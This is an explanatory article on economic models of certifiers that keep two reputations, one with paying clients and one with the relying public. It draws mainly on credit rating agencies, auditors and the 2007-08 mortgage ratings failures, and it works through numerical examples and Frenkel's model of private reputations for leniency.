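# Double-reputation models of certifiers: reputation with paying clients and reputation with the public

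## Why a certifier has two audiences

A certifier is a third party that judges the quality of a product for people who cannot judge it themselves. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, auditors check company accounts, and some organisations now test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Most certifiers deal with both clients and the public. The client, such as a bond issuer, supplies the product and normally pays for the verdict. The public, such as bond investors, relies on the verdict and usually pays nothing. Investors want a certifier that is accurate and strict, while a client with a poor product prefers a lenient one. Economists have modelled a certifier that maintains a reputation with each group, and Sivan Frenkel coined the term "double reputation" for this in 2015.

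### Why buyers need a certifier

Suppose half the bonds in a market are sound, worth $100 each to an investor, and half are weak, worth $40 each. The owner of a sound bond won't sell for less than $80, while the owner of a weak bond will accept any price. An investor who cannot tell the two apart will pay no more than the average, $70. At that price the owners of sound bonds won't sell, investors realise that only weak bonds remain, and the price drops to $40. No sound bonds are sold, even though each sale would have produced a gain of $20 for buyer and seller to share.

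Economists call this adverse selection: one side of a market knows more about its own quality than the other side can find out, and low-quality sellers crowd out better ones. White (2013), in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, notes that a lender without protection would probably end up with a high share of borrowers who will not repay. Bouvard and Levy (2013), in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*, start their model from the same problem. When good products are rare enough, no price is acceptable to both buyers and the owners of good products.

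A certifier that could sort the bonds perfectly would let the sound ones sell at $100, and their owners would pay up to $20 for the service. Real certifiers make mistakes, so suppose that ours passes every sound bond and also a fraction *q* of the weak ones. A certified bond is then worth (100 + 40*q*) / (1 + *q*) dollars on average, which is $100 when *q* is zero and $80 when *q* is one half. If *q* is above one half, the owners of sound bonds withdraw again and the certificate is worthless. The certifier can therefore pass nearly half of the weak bonds and still have customers of both kinds.

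### How the issuer came to pay

For about sixty years, investors paid for bond ratings. John Moody published the first publicly available ones in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds, and later rating firms also sold their ratings to readers. In the 1930s, American bank regulators began to write ratings into their rules, which made a good rating valuable to the borrower whether or not it was accurate.

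Rating agencies switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the firm that wants the rating buys it, around 1970. White cites a 1968 newspaper report on Standard & Poor's (S&P) decision to charge municipal borrowers, and Smith and Wright (2021), in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis*, date Moody's decision to charge for corporate ratings to October 1970. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let a subscriber cheaply copy a rating manual for everyone else, so few people had a reason to buy one. Molé (1994), then general counsel of Moody's, gave a similar account in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He wrote that the firm needed more resources to cover a growing number of complicated securities, and that it had a "free rider" problem because anyone could copy and pass on a published rating. He added that bond prices generally reflect ratings, so an investor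 can benefit from a rating without knowing that it exists.

White is more careful, noting that nobody has thoroughly explored the reasons for the switch. He adds another possible reason. Regulators' rules meant that issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to banks and insurers, so the agencies may have noticed that issuers would pay. The two explanations are compatible, since the first explains why the old income was shrinking and White's explains why a new source was available.

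Returning to the old model, in which investors pay for ratings, would not be an easy cure. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, find that this model is efficient if it can overcome the free-rider problem, and that otherwise the market produces too few ratings. The history is consistent with this. Smith and Wright cite older research showing that Moody's had a total staff of no more than four between 1920 and 1935. By 1995 it had 560 analysts, and S&P had 800.

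*Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013) reports a typical rating fee of 4 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the amount borrowed on a new long-term corporate bond, or $80,000 to $100,000 on an issue of $200 million. Moody's disclosed fees ranging from $1,500 to $2.4 million. In 2006, its ratings unit received about 86% of its revenue from issuers.

How the fee was split mattered as much as its size. Jeon and Lovo quote congressional testimony by the law professor John Coffee, who described clients making one payment for advice and an indication of the likely rating, and another for the rating itself if they still wanted it. A client who disliked the indication could decline the rating, and investors would never learn of the indication. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the three main rating agencies to agree to charge upfront.

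People in the business saw the conflict of interest from the start. When a reporter asked in 1968 whether fees from issuers might create one, a vice-president of S&P said no. Molé was franker in his letter. He accepted that charging issuers put the firm's independence at risk, but he trusted its structural safeguards and a culture formed over sixty years of not taking issuers' money.

### How economists model reputation

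That defence rests on reputation. In the models, the certifier has a hidden "type", for instance strict or lax, and its reputation is the probability the audience assigns to its being strict. After each outcome, the audience updates this probability by Bayes' rule, raising it if a strict certifier was more likely than a lax one to produce that outcome. In Bouvard and Levy's version, the type is the quality of the certifier's technology, and even the certifier does not know it. In other models, the certifier knows its own type.

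Take the bond market above. A strict certifier wrongly passes 10% of weak bonds and a lax one 50%, and investors begin by thinking it 60% likely that theirs is strict. Then a bond that it passed turns out to be weak. The new probability is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.06 / 0.26 ≈ 0.23.

One mistake has lowered the certifier's reputation from 60% to 23%. If it had caught the weak bond instead, its reputation would have risen to 73% by the same calculation, so in this case a failure lowers reputation far more than a success raises it.

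Reputation matters to the certifier because its future income depends on it. At a reputation of 60%, investors expect the certifier to pass 26% of weak bonds, a certified bond sells for about $87.60, and the owner of a sound bond will pay a fee of up to about $7.60. At 23%, the certified price is about $82.60 and the highest possible fee is about $2.60. A single exposed mistake, which lowers reputation from 60% to 23%, therefore cuts the most the certifier can charge on each later bond by two thirds. The certifier stays honest if that loss is greater than what a client would pay for a favour today.

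The example makes this mechanism look stronger than it is, because investors learn for certain that the bond was weak. In practice they see only that a borrower has defaulted, and sound borrowers sometimes default too. Molé insisted that a default on a top-rated bond does not prove the rating was wrong, and that the fair test is how well ratings as a whole match defaults over time. Suppose that 10% of sound bonds and 50% of weak bonds default. A default on a certified bond then lowers the certifier's reputation only from 60% to 39%. Public opinion can therefore discipline a certifier less when bad verdicts are less closely linked to visible failures.

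In the same example, clients disagree about what a good certifier is. If everybody knows that the certifier is strict, the owner of a sound bond gains about $14.50 from a certificate, before the fee, and the owner of a weak bond can expect about $5.50, since the bond will probably fail the test. If everybody knows that the certifier is lax, the sound bond's owner gains nothing and the weak bond's owner can expect $20. The weak bond's owner can expect even more, almost $24, if the owner privately knows that the certifier is lax while investors still think it 60% likely to be strict. Frenkel's model describes this last situation.

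### Two accounts from inside Moody's

Bouvard and Levy juxtapose remarks by two former Moody's executives. Thomas McGuire, once an executive vice-president, said that "what's driving us is primarily the issue of preserving our track record", and called that record the firm's bread and butter. His account matches the model on the previous pages, in which investors' belief is the certifier's asset and no single client's fee is worth damaging it.

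Mark Froeba, a lawyer, spent ten years in the Moody's group that rated collateralised debt obligations (CDOs, securities that bankers build out of pools of other debts). In *Testimony of Mark Froeba*, Froeba (2010) told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that senior managers had changed the firm's culture with the stated aim of making it more "business friendly". He dated the change to 2000, when Moody's became an independent listed company and could pay its managers partly in its stock. He said that in 1997 an analyst's worst fear was contributing to a wrong rating and damaging the firm's reputation for accuracy, but by 2007 it was being singled out for losing the firm market share or upsetting a client.

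Froeba said of Moody's that "There was never an explicit directive to subordinate rating quality to market share," but that support for any analysis that threatened market share disappeared. He also said that managers met the large investment banks and invited them to name "problem" analysts. The banks learned that they could ask to keep a particular analyst off their deals, or to have a "flexible" one on all of them. Investors read only the finished ratings and had no part in those conversations, so the banks could judge Moody's leniency from information the public did not have.

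Froeba spoke only from his own experience, and by then he worked for a firm that advised on CDOs. His date may also be too neat. According to Institutional Investor's *Did II Say That*, the magazine was already writing in October 1995 that the agencies were "bare-knuckle brawling for market share" in structured finance, and that commercial pressure on standards was most likely to show up there. But others can check his claim, and he told the commission how. If he was right, ratings should have stayed accurate wherever Moody's had no serious competitor, and the firm's methods should have changed when its market share came under threat.

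### The ratings of 2007 and 2008

Structured finance pools loans and cuts the pool into slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Junior tranches take the first losses, so senior ones can earn the top grade, AAA, even when the underlying loans are poor. Jeon and Lovo report that roughly 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, against fewer than 1% of corporate bonds. Those grades depended on very optimistic assumptions about how many borrowers would default together. Fitch's model in 2007 assumed that house prices would keep rising, and would have broken down if they fell by 2%. Prices fell much further, and Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches.

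The agencies may have given issuers the ratings they paid for, as the US Department of Justice alleged of S&P when it sued in 2013. S&P settled for $1.5 billion two years later. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) disagrees, concluding that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better and that decades of easy income had let that skill decline. New issues of bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P had practically no new fees of that kind left to win. Yet in July 2008 it still gave investment-grade ratings to 39 of 257 bonds that analysts at the bank UBS expected to lose all their principal, and all 257 did.

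That is a fair objection to the idea that removing the fee would repair the ratings at once. It is weaker as proof that fees had not mattered, since the original grades date from the height of the business, and the banks that had arranged the subprime deals still had other securities to rate. The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) defends issuer-pays on other grounds, noting that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This is good evidence that the agencies could rank securities, but it does not settle whether they inflated the grades, because raising every grade by a notch or two doesn't change their order.

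However, issuers had been paying the agencies since about 1970, and for most of that time nobody complained that the agencies were too lenient. White finds no noticeable case in the 1980s or 1990s of an agency giving in to an issuer's pressure, and says the agencies were known for being tough in those years. The same few firms, still paid by issuers, kept investors' trust for three decades and then lost it over one class of security. So who pays cannot be the whole explanation. The harder question is under what conditions a certifier's reputation with paying clients outweighs its reputation with the public.

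## The case that public reputation keeps certifiers honest

The traditional argument is that certifiers should rarely favor paying clients over the public, because clients need the public to trust the certifier as much as the certifier does. An issuer buys a rating because investors accept a lower interest rate on a bond that a trusted agency has approved. If investors stop believing the agency, its ratings no longer affect interest rates, and issuers have no reason to buy them. Jeon and Lovo call this the "reputation intermediary" view, in which the issuer in effect pays to use the agency's reputation.

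Even the owner of a weak bond needs a credible certifier. In the bond market described earlier, if everyone knows that a certifier passes every bond, a weak bond sells for $40, the same as without a certificate. So the owner of a weak bond wants a certifier that is lenient with that bond and strict with all others. No certifier can offer this to every weak client, but it could offer it to a few, so the argument depends on what stops it from doing so.

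### Why an auditor with many clients can refuse one

An auditor's existing clients are worth more to it than new ones. It already knows their business, and a client that leaves has to pay another auditor to learn it, so the incumbent can charge somewhat more than the work costs. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent. It gives each client leverage, because the auditor loses the surplus if the client leaves. But DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that the surplus from all the other clients gives the auditor a reason to resist that client's pressure.

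Suppose an auditor has *N* equally valuable clients, and one of them will leave unless it gets a clean report on bad accounts. If the auditor refuses, it loses that client, but if it complies, there is a probability *p* that the public finds out and it loses all *N*. It therefore does better to refuse when *pN* is greater than 1. An auditor with five clients gives in unless the probability of exposure is above 20%, while one with 200 clients refuses at anything above 0.5%. The fees from the other clients work like a deposit, larger for bigger auditors, that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating.

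DeAngelo defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. This is one of the two most cited definitions, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring Audit Quality*. Her argument about auditor size mainly concerns reporting, which requires independence, rather than discovery, which requires skill.

Size is only a rough guide, because the auditor's incentive depends on the share of its income that comes from the client making the demand. If one client supplies 30% of the surplus, the exposure probability has to be above 30% to keep the auditor honest, however many small clients make up the rest. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) accordingly treats diversified fee income as the key ingredient in an auditor's private incentives. The calculation also assumes that every client leaves after an exposure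 and that the firm decides as a whole, but the partner who signs the accounts may depend heavily on one client even when the firm does not.

### Why a rating agency does the work

The rating agency in Cole and Cooley's model is tempted to save money by skipping research, whereas DeAngelo's auditor is tempted by a client. The agency charges a fee *c* for each rating and has to spend *e* to find out how risky the bond is. A dishonest agency does no research and assigns ratings at random. At the end of each period, investors learn how risky every bond was. The agency has rated so many bonds that investors can tell its ratings were random, and nobody hires it again.

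Let β be the value today of a dollar received one period from now. An honest agency earns *c* − *e* on each rating in every period, which is worth (*c* − *e*) / (1 − β) today. A dishonest one earns *c* once. Honesty pays if

(*c* − *e*) / (1 − β) > *c*,

which simplifies to *e* < β*c*. If β is 0.9 and the fee is $100,000, the agency will be honest as long as the research costs less than $90,000.

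A rating agency needs a profit margin to protect if reputation is to keep it honest. Cole and Cooley find that agencies may earn profits that competition cannot remove, because an agency that cut its fee too far would lose its reason to be honest, and investors would know it. They think this case best fits an industry that a few firms have long dominated. They also find an outcome in which nobody trusts or buys ratings and no agency has a reason to do honest work. Reputation can therefore keep an agency honest only if investors start out expecting honesty.

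In this model, it hardly matters for accuracy whether the issuer or the investor pays. An issuer can still deprive investors of information by hiding a rating it dislikes, but the published ratings are sound. In *Rating Agencies* (2014), an earlier version of the work, Cole and Cooley called much of the regulators' concern about issuer-pays "a distraction". Cooley had sat on the board of managers of S&P's ratings company and was a consultant to it in 2014. Both versions disclose the S&P connection.

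The conclusion depends on how quickly investors learn the truth. Suppose an agency saves $60,000 per rating by skipping the research, and investors detect a period of careless work with probability *d*. If they do, the agency loses future profits worth $360,000 today. It will do the research only if *d* is more than one in six. An agency that rates ordinary corporate bonds, which have long default records, probably meets that condition. It is much less clear that an agency rating mortgage securities meets it while house prices are rising.

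### When the agency spends its good name

*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the rating agencies' defence that lax ratings would put their reputation at too much risk. Its model has a single agency, which is one of two types. A committed agency always reports what it finds, while an opportunistic agency gives whichever rating earns it the most over time. Investors can't see which type the agency is, and its reputation is their belief that it is committed.

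In each period an issuer brings a project and the agency privately learns something about its quality. A project with a low rating does not go ahead, so the agency collects a fee only for a high rating. The fee rises with the agency's reputation. An opportunistic agency that finds a bad project can turn it down, earning nothing today but protecting its reputation. It can also give the project a high rating and take the fee, at the risk that the project fails and investors infer that the agency approved a bad project.

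Suppose an agency with an excellent name earns $1 million for each high rating, sees one complex project a year, and finds that half of them are bad. Each bad project it passes has a 10% chance of failing and ruining the agency. If β is 0.9, an honest agency's future income from these projects is worth $4.5 million today. Passing a bad project brings in $1 million and costs $450,000 in expected future income, so the agency passes it.

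If the agency also earns $1 million a year from rating ordinary bonds, and would lose that income too if investors found it out, its future income is worth $13.5 million. The expected cost of passing the bad project rises to $1.35 million, so the agency turns it down. In this example, the agency starts turning down bad projects when ordinary bonds supply about 55% of an honest agency's income. Mathis and colleagues prove more generally that reputation disciplines the agency only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, an opportunistic agency is always lax with some probability.

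They also find that such an agency always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. Although it then has the most to lose, it also earns the highest fee for a false rating, and further honesty can hardly improve its reputation. Suppose the agency in the example earns $300,000 a year from ordinary bonds. With an excellent reputation, it gives up about $800,000 in expected future income for a fee of $1 million, so it cheats. With a middling reputation, it might earn only $400,000 for the same false rating, while expecting to reach the $1 million fee next year if it stays honest. Cheating would again lose it about $800,000 in expected future income, so it stays honest. Jeon and Lovo describe a similar pattern in a model by Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, in which an agency first builds a reputation for truthful ratings and then sells high ratings to any issuer that will pay for them.

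This prediction fits the timing of the crisis better than any explanation based on issuer-pays alone. White found the agencies tough through the 1980s and 1990s, when they had a strong reputation but little income from complex securities. They went wrong when that income had become large and their reputation was still strong. Mathis and colleagues support their prediction with evidence that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA by the three main agencies rose over the preceding eight years. However, an agency that was optimistic about house prices would also have given more AAA ratings, so the trend cannot show whether greed or error was the cause. Mathis and colleagues propose replacing issuer-pays with what they call a platform-pays model.

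### Booms and busts

The trade-off changes with the economy. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010) model an agency that chooses how much to spend on analysts, not whether to lie. Better analysts catch more of the bad investments. Investors trust the agency until something it rated highly defaults, and then never rely on its ratings again. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro admit that this punishment is extreme, but cite the fall of the audit firm Arthur Andersen as a similar real case.

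Let *F* be the fee for a good rating, *g* the share of investments that are good, *z* the chance that an analyst catches a bad one, *w* the analyst's wage, and *p* the chance that a bad investment defaults. The agency's business is then worth

*V* = *F*[*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *z*)] − *w* + β[1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *z*)*p*]*V*.

The first term is the fee, which the agency earns on every good investment and on every bad one that its analyst misses. The last term is the value of staying in business, multiplied by the chance that no wrongly approved investment defaults this period. Catching one more bad investment is therefore worth β*pV* − *F* to the agency, because it protects the agency's future business from a possible default but loses the fee.

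In a boom, fees are high and defaults are rare, so accuracy is worth less to a rating agency. Suppose the agency's future business is worth $8 million on average, whether this year is a boom or a recession. In a recession, with a fee of $500,000 and a 40% chance that a bad investment defaults, catching a bad investment is worth $2.38 million to the agency. In a boom, with a fee of $1 million and a 20% chance of default, it is worth $440,000. Good analysts also cost more in a boom, because banks compete for them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite a press report that Goldman Sachs and similar firms offered million-dollar packages to rating agency staff at the height of the mortgage boom. They conclude that ratings are less accurate in booms.

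The result depends partly on how long booms last. If a boom is likely to continue, the agency has more future income to protect and invests more in accuracy, whereas a likely recession gives it more reason to favor immediate profit. Competition with a similar agency can also weaken the incentive to be accurate. Part of the reward for staying accurate is the chance that the rival will be ruined first, so if the rival becomes more careful, that reward shrinks and the agency becomes less careful.

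Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also offer a way to reconcile the fee explanation of the crisis with Lucas's explanation, that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better. In their model, the agency buys skill, and it buys less when accuracy is less profitable. They quote an S&P employee who wrote in October 2006 that the firm was severely understaffed and on "a downward spiral of morale, analytical leadership/quality and client service". Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, so the big agencies could presumably have afforded more analysts. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that agencies mostly adjusted their models' results upwards, that these adjustments grew substantially from 2003 to 2007, and that they were linked to later downgrades. A staff shortage alone would not explain why the adjustments were mostly upward.

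Reputation can also produce bad ratings when no fee is at stake. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which an agency wants only to look well informed but cannot be sure its information is right. Suppose everyone believes that 95% of a class of bonds are sound, and the agency's research is right 80% of the time. If the research marks a bond as weak, the bond is still 83% likely to be sound, so the agency does best to ignore its research and agree with everyone else. In this model, the agency is least likely to contradict the common view when that view is wrong, which is when a rating would be most useful.

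### Whether there is a name to lose on a new product

The legal scholar Hunt (2009) challenges the reputation argument in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, arguing that an agency cannot have a valuable reputation for rating something it has never rated before. Bankers had sold mortgage securities in tranches since the 1980s, but securities backed by subprime loans became important only in the 2000s. An agency that knew it could not rate them well had no record in that market to damage, so it had an incentive to rate them anyway. Hunt adds that investors can sensibly rely on such ratings even if they know that some are poor, as long as ratings of new products are good enough on average.

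One reply is that an agency has the same name on everything it rates. Moody's and S&P used the same letters for mortgage tranches as for corporate bonds, and Hunt himself notes that they described the grades as consistent between old and new products. Investors trusted AAA on a new security because they trusted it on corporate bonds. If investors respond to a new product's failure by losing trust in all of an agency's ratings, the agency also risks its income from corporate ratings, and the agency in the example above turns the bad project down.

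Hunt argues that low-quality ratings of new products have not in practice harmed the agencies' other business, and that even if they did, a large enough new market would still make the risk worth taking. Events after 2008 mostly support his first claim. Cole and Cooley, who otherwise defend the agencies' incentives, observe that the agencies seem to have lost reputation only for the mortgage securities they got wrong. That market had shrunk rapidly by then, so the agencies had little business left in it to lose. This is a problem for the reputation argument, because in Mathis and colleagues' model, income from ordinary ratings keeps an agency honest only if the agency would lose that income for misbehaving elsewhere.

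An agency might still hold back from a new market because it hopes to build a good name there, but Hunt doubts that waiting would be more profitable than entering at once. Jeon and Lovo's theoretical work gives another reason for doubt. In their model, a patient monopolist can commit itself to truthful ratings, and the public eventually learns how accurate it is. A new agency that has to reach a certain reputation within a limited time cannot credibly make that commitment, because it needs to look good too soon. That result is about new agencies, not new products, but an agency with a short time to win a new market would face similar pressure.

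Hunt proposes a "disclose or disgorge" rule. A rating agency would have to give up its profits on a new kind of product if its ratings turned out to be poor, unless it had warned investors at the time that the ratings were of low quality. He points out that people who believe that reputation keeps agencies honest can hardly object that this is impractical, since reputation also requires somebody to judge afterwards whether the ratings were good.

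### Ratings that a rule requires

Another objection is that many people who use ratings do not care whether the ratings are accurate. The argument that agencies sell "regulatory licences" comes mainly from Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). In 1975 the SEC began giving certain agencies an official status and letting broker-dealers hold less capital against bonds that those agencies rated highly. Later rules limited money market funds to highly rated securities. An investor under such a rule will pay more for a bond with the right grade even if the grade adds no information about the risk. Issuers will therefore pay for the grade, and an agency that has lost its reputation can keep selling it as long as it keeps its official status.

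Jeon and Lovo report a study by Kisgen and Strahan of Dominion Bond Rating Service, a smaller agency that the SEC recognised in 2003. Recognition let investors use the agency's ratings to meet their regulatory requirements, and yields on the bonds it rated moved as a result. The effect was strongest around the line between investment grade and speculative grade, where the rules matter most. This is some evidence that part of what an issuer buys is a regulatory licence, but it does not show how large a part.

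Opp, Opp and Harris published a formal model of regulation in 2013. Jeon and Lovo group their model with others in which a rating agency can commit in advance to a rating policy and some investors will pay more for highly rated bonds however accurate the ratings are, most plausibly because a rule requires them to hold rated bonds. These investors make a high rating more valuable to issuers, so the agency has less reason to pay for good information or publish bad news, and its ratings become inflated.

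Cole and Cooley go further, with a model in which nobody is fooled. Some investors want to take risks, perhaps because deposit insurance will cover their losses, but a rule restricts them to the safest bonds. They knowingly benefit when an agency labels somewhat riskier bonds as safe. Other investors take their business on those bonds elsewhere but still trust the agency's other ratings. Because the relying public, or part of it, wants leniency as much as the issuer does, having investors pay for ratings would not help. Cole and Cooley therefore blame regulators rather than the fee issuers pay.

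This explanation has the same problem as the issuer-pays explanation. American bank rules had relied on ratings since the 1930s, and for most of that time the ratings were sound. Cole and Cooley reply that demand for safe assets grew while the supply shrank. The US government's deficit fell from $290 billion in 1992 to $22 billion in 1997 and became a surplus in 1998, so the Treasury issued less debt just as banks and traders needed more safe securities as collateral. Bankers then made substitutes out of mortgages. This is plausible, but the agencies rated corporate bonds under the same kind of rules, and Cole and Cooley say those ratings held up because mistakes in them would have been far more apparent. Regulation made inflated ratings valuable, but it seems to have corrupted ratings only where investors would be slow to notice.

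A rating agency's regulatory licence also depends on what regulators think of it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro suggest that an agency with a protected position should worry about how sympathetic its regulators will be, as well as about losing issuers. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. But Jeon and Lovo point out that private contracts and investment guidelines also use ratings, so removing them from the rules would not eliminate the demand for them.

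### What the client knows

In all of these models, only a certifier's reputation with the relying public matters. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro assume that issuers have no private information about their own investments and see the same ratings and defaults as investors. In Cole and Cooley's basic model, the issuer starts with the same beliefs about its bond as everyone else. In the model by Mathis and colleagues, the fee rises and falls with the public's trust. Clients can refuse to pay, and DeAngelo's client can threaten to leave, but the certifier would lose only that client's fee. No client in these models chooses a certifier based on information about it that the public lacks.

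Jeon and Lovo's survey suggests that this argument is incomplete. They list several conditions under which reputation leads to truthful ratings. One, from the models of Frenkel and of Bouvard and Levy, is that the agency's reputation for truthfulness must not be too strong among issuers who know the quality of their own bonds. Issuers with poor bonds avoid an agency that they expect to be truthful, so a stronger reputation can lose it business. Froeba's account of Moody's shows how issuers might also come to know more about the agency than investors do.

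## A private reputation for leniency: Frenkel's model

In *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015), Sivan Frenkel, a finance economist at Tel Aviv University, models a market in which issuers know things that investors do not. The rating agency wants investors to find it credible, which is the public reputation described above, but it also has a reason to develop a private reputation among issuers for leniency. Frenkel concludes that where issuers are few, the two aims together may lead the agency to inflate its ratings, because a false good rating shows an issuer that the agency is lenient.

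### Who knows what

The model has an agency, issuers and investors. Its ratings are cheap talk, meaning messages that cost the sender nothing and matter only as far as the listener trusts the sender. Earlier models of this kind of reputation had one audience. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque studied insiders and "gurus" who use privileged information to manipulate markets in 1992, and Mathis and colleagues studied rating agencies in a similar way. Frenkel adds a second audience, which wants something different from the first.

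The agency in Frenkel's model can be one of two types. *An experimental investigation of rating-market regulation* (Keser, Özgümüs and colleagues, 2017) compares this model with a simpler one that also has two types. In the simpler model, a truthful agency always reports the quality it finds. A cooperative agency gives everything a good rating, except perhaps near the end of the relationship, when it has little future business to protect.

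Nobody outside the agency knows its type, but issuers get better evidence about it than investors do. Frenkel's agency deals with the same issuer repeatedly, and Bouvard and Levy point out that this issuer can accumulate private information about the agency. An issuer that knows its bond is weak immediately learns something about the agency if the bond gets a good rating. Investors see the same rating but don't know that the bond is weak, though they may find out later if the issuer defaults. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, also identify this difference in information as the key to Frenkel's model.

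The agency in the model by Mathis and colleagues gives a false rating to collect today's fee, but an agency that wants a private reputation does so to win the issuer's next deals. It therefore has a motive to inflate ratings even if it has already been paid.

### The two reputations in numbers

This illustration uses invented figures, not Frenkel's. Thirty percent of products are bad. Clients and the public both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the certifier is lenient. A lenient certifier passes everything, while a strict one passes every good product and 5% of the bad ones. A bad product that passes has a 10% chance of failing in a way the public notices.

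A client whose bad product has just passed compares two explanations. A lenient certifier was certain to pass it, and a strict one had a 5% chance of doing so. The client's belief that the certifier is lenient becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2 / 0.24 ≈ 83%.

The public sees a pass and, most of the time, no failure afterwards. A lenient certifier produces that result for 97% of products: all the good ones, which are 70% of the total, and nine tenths of the bad ones, which are another 27%. For a strict certifier the figure is 71.35%. The public's belief becomes

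(0.2 × 0.97) / (0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.7135) ≈ 25%.

If the product does fail visibly, the public learns that it was bad and reaches the client's 83%.

| What happens | Client's belief that the certifier is lenient | Public's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before any verdict | 20% | 20% |
| A bad product passes and nothing goes wrong | 83% | 25% |
| The same product then fails in public | 83% | 83% |

The client knows after one deal that a certifier is lenient. The public may need dozens of deals to learn this, because only 3% of a lenient certifier's verdicts lead to a visible failure.

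But the public can also learn from how often the certifier rejects products. A strict certifier rejects more than a quarter of them and a lenient one rejects none, so ten straight passes without a visible failure would raise the public's belief that the certifier is lenient from 20% to 84%. This inference requires the public to hear about rejections. If rejected clients withdraw without the public knowing, it sees only passes, whichever type the certifier is. A pass without a failure then lowers the public's belief slightly, from 20% to 19.5%, because a strict certifier's passes fail less often. A private reputation for leniency is therefore easiest to keep where rejections stay hidden, or where the certifier rejects enough other clients to look strict.

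### Why rational investors do not remove the problem

Because investors in the example know that some certifiers are lenient, they pay less for every certified product. As before, a sound bond is worth $100 and a weak one $40. At a 20% chance of leniency, investors expect 9.3% of certified bonds to be weak, so they pay $94.40. They would pay about $98.70 if they knew that the certifier was strict and $82 if they knew that it was lenient.

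Investors break even on average at $94.40, but they can't limit the discount to the lenient certifier's bonds. Clients of a lenient certifier sell their bonds for $12.40 more than the bonds are worth on average, while clients of a strict one sell theirs for about $4.30 less. Being strict doesn't get an agency's clients a higher price until investors can tell that the agency is strict, and the people best placed to tell them are clients who profit when investors don't know.

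Real investors may not even discount ratings correctly on average. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose terms depend on the borrower's credit rating. The lending banks allowed for the agencies' conflicts of interest when they set the price, and they were more likely to sell loans with greater conflicts. Buyers in the secondary market allowed for the conflicts less. This suggests that the investors furthest from the deal, who most need the rating, are the least likely to discount it enough.

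### Why it takes a few clients who return often

The illustration also shows why the number of clients matters. Suppose the certifier charges $10 in advance, whatever the verdict, and an uncertified bond sells for $40. The owner of a weak bond gains $54.40 if it passes. At first the owner puts the chance of a pass at 24%, so the expected gain is about $13, which is more than the fee, and the test is worth trying. If the bond fails, the owner concludes that the certifier is strict and from then on brings only sound bonds. If it passes, the owner puts the chance of a pass next time at 84% and brings weak bonds as well as sound ones.

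The certifier therefore gives up a $10 fee on every later weak bond this client would have brought if it rejects the first one. If it passes the first one, it takes a 10% chance of exposure on that bond and on each later weak bond. If each exposure costs it $75 in other business, the expected cost is $7.50 per weak bond.

A client that never returns gives the certifier no reason to be lenient, since the fee is already paid and passing a weak bond can only hurt the certifier. If the client will bring *n* more weak bonds, leniency earns 10*n* dollars and costs 7.5(*n* + 1), so it is profitable when *n* is greater than 3. Since 30% of bonds are weak, the client must have more than ten further bonds to certify. With twenty more bonds, six of them weak, the certifier gains $60 in fees and expects to lose $52.50.

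This is much simpler than Frenkel's model, but it shows why he ties inflation to markets with few issuers. If a handful of issuers bring all the bonds, each one's private opinion of the agency affects a long series of fees, but that opinion matters little if hundreds of issuers bring one bond each.

Repeat business alone does not make leniency worthwhile. If exposure cost this certifier $100 or more, ten times its fee, it would be strict with every client, no matter how often they returned. If the chance of exposure were 1% instead of 10%, the threshold would be $1,000, a hundred times the fee. So a private reputation for leniency is worth having only if the public is also slow to notice mistakes or mild in punishing them.

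### Mortgage securities and corporate bonds

Frenkel's account helps explain why issuer-pays ratings remained reliable for corporate bonds but failed for mortgage securities. Many companies sell corporate bonds, most of them only occasionally. Keser and colleagues note that Frenkel cites studies of inflated ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs, and that both markets are highly concentrated.

The legal issuer of a mortgage security is a trust that exists for one deal, so the client that returns is the bank behind the trust. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, give the example of a 2008 deal worth $1,166 million and backed by 79 commercial mortgages. The issuer was a trust carrying J.P. Morgan Chase's name, and the underwriter was J.P. Morgan. The American market for securities backed by commercial mortgages produced around 200 deals a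 year between 2005 and 2007.

Baghai and Becker also describe how agencies come to rate such a deal, largely out of investors' sight. Several months before the sale, the issuer privately tells the agencies about it. Each agency does a preliminary analysis and tells the issuer, among other things, how much of the pool must sit below a given slice for it to earn a given grade. The issuer then chooses which agencies to hire, and the median deal has two. The issuer announces the deal to investors only later, and they receive a report with the chosen agencies' preliminary ratings. By then the issuer has seen how every agency it approached treats its loans.

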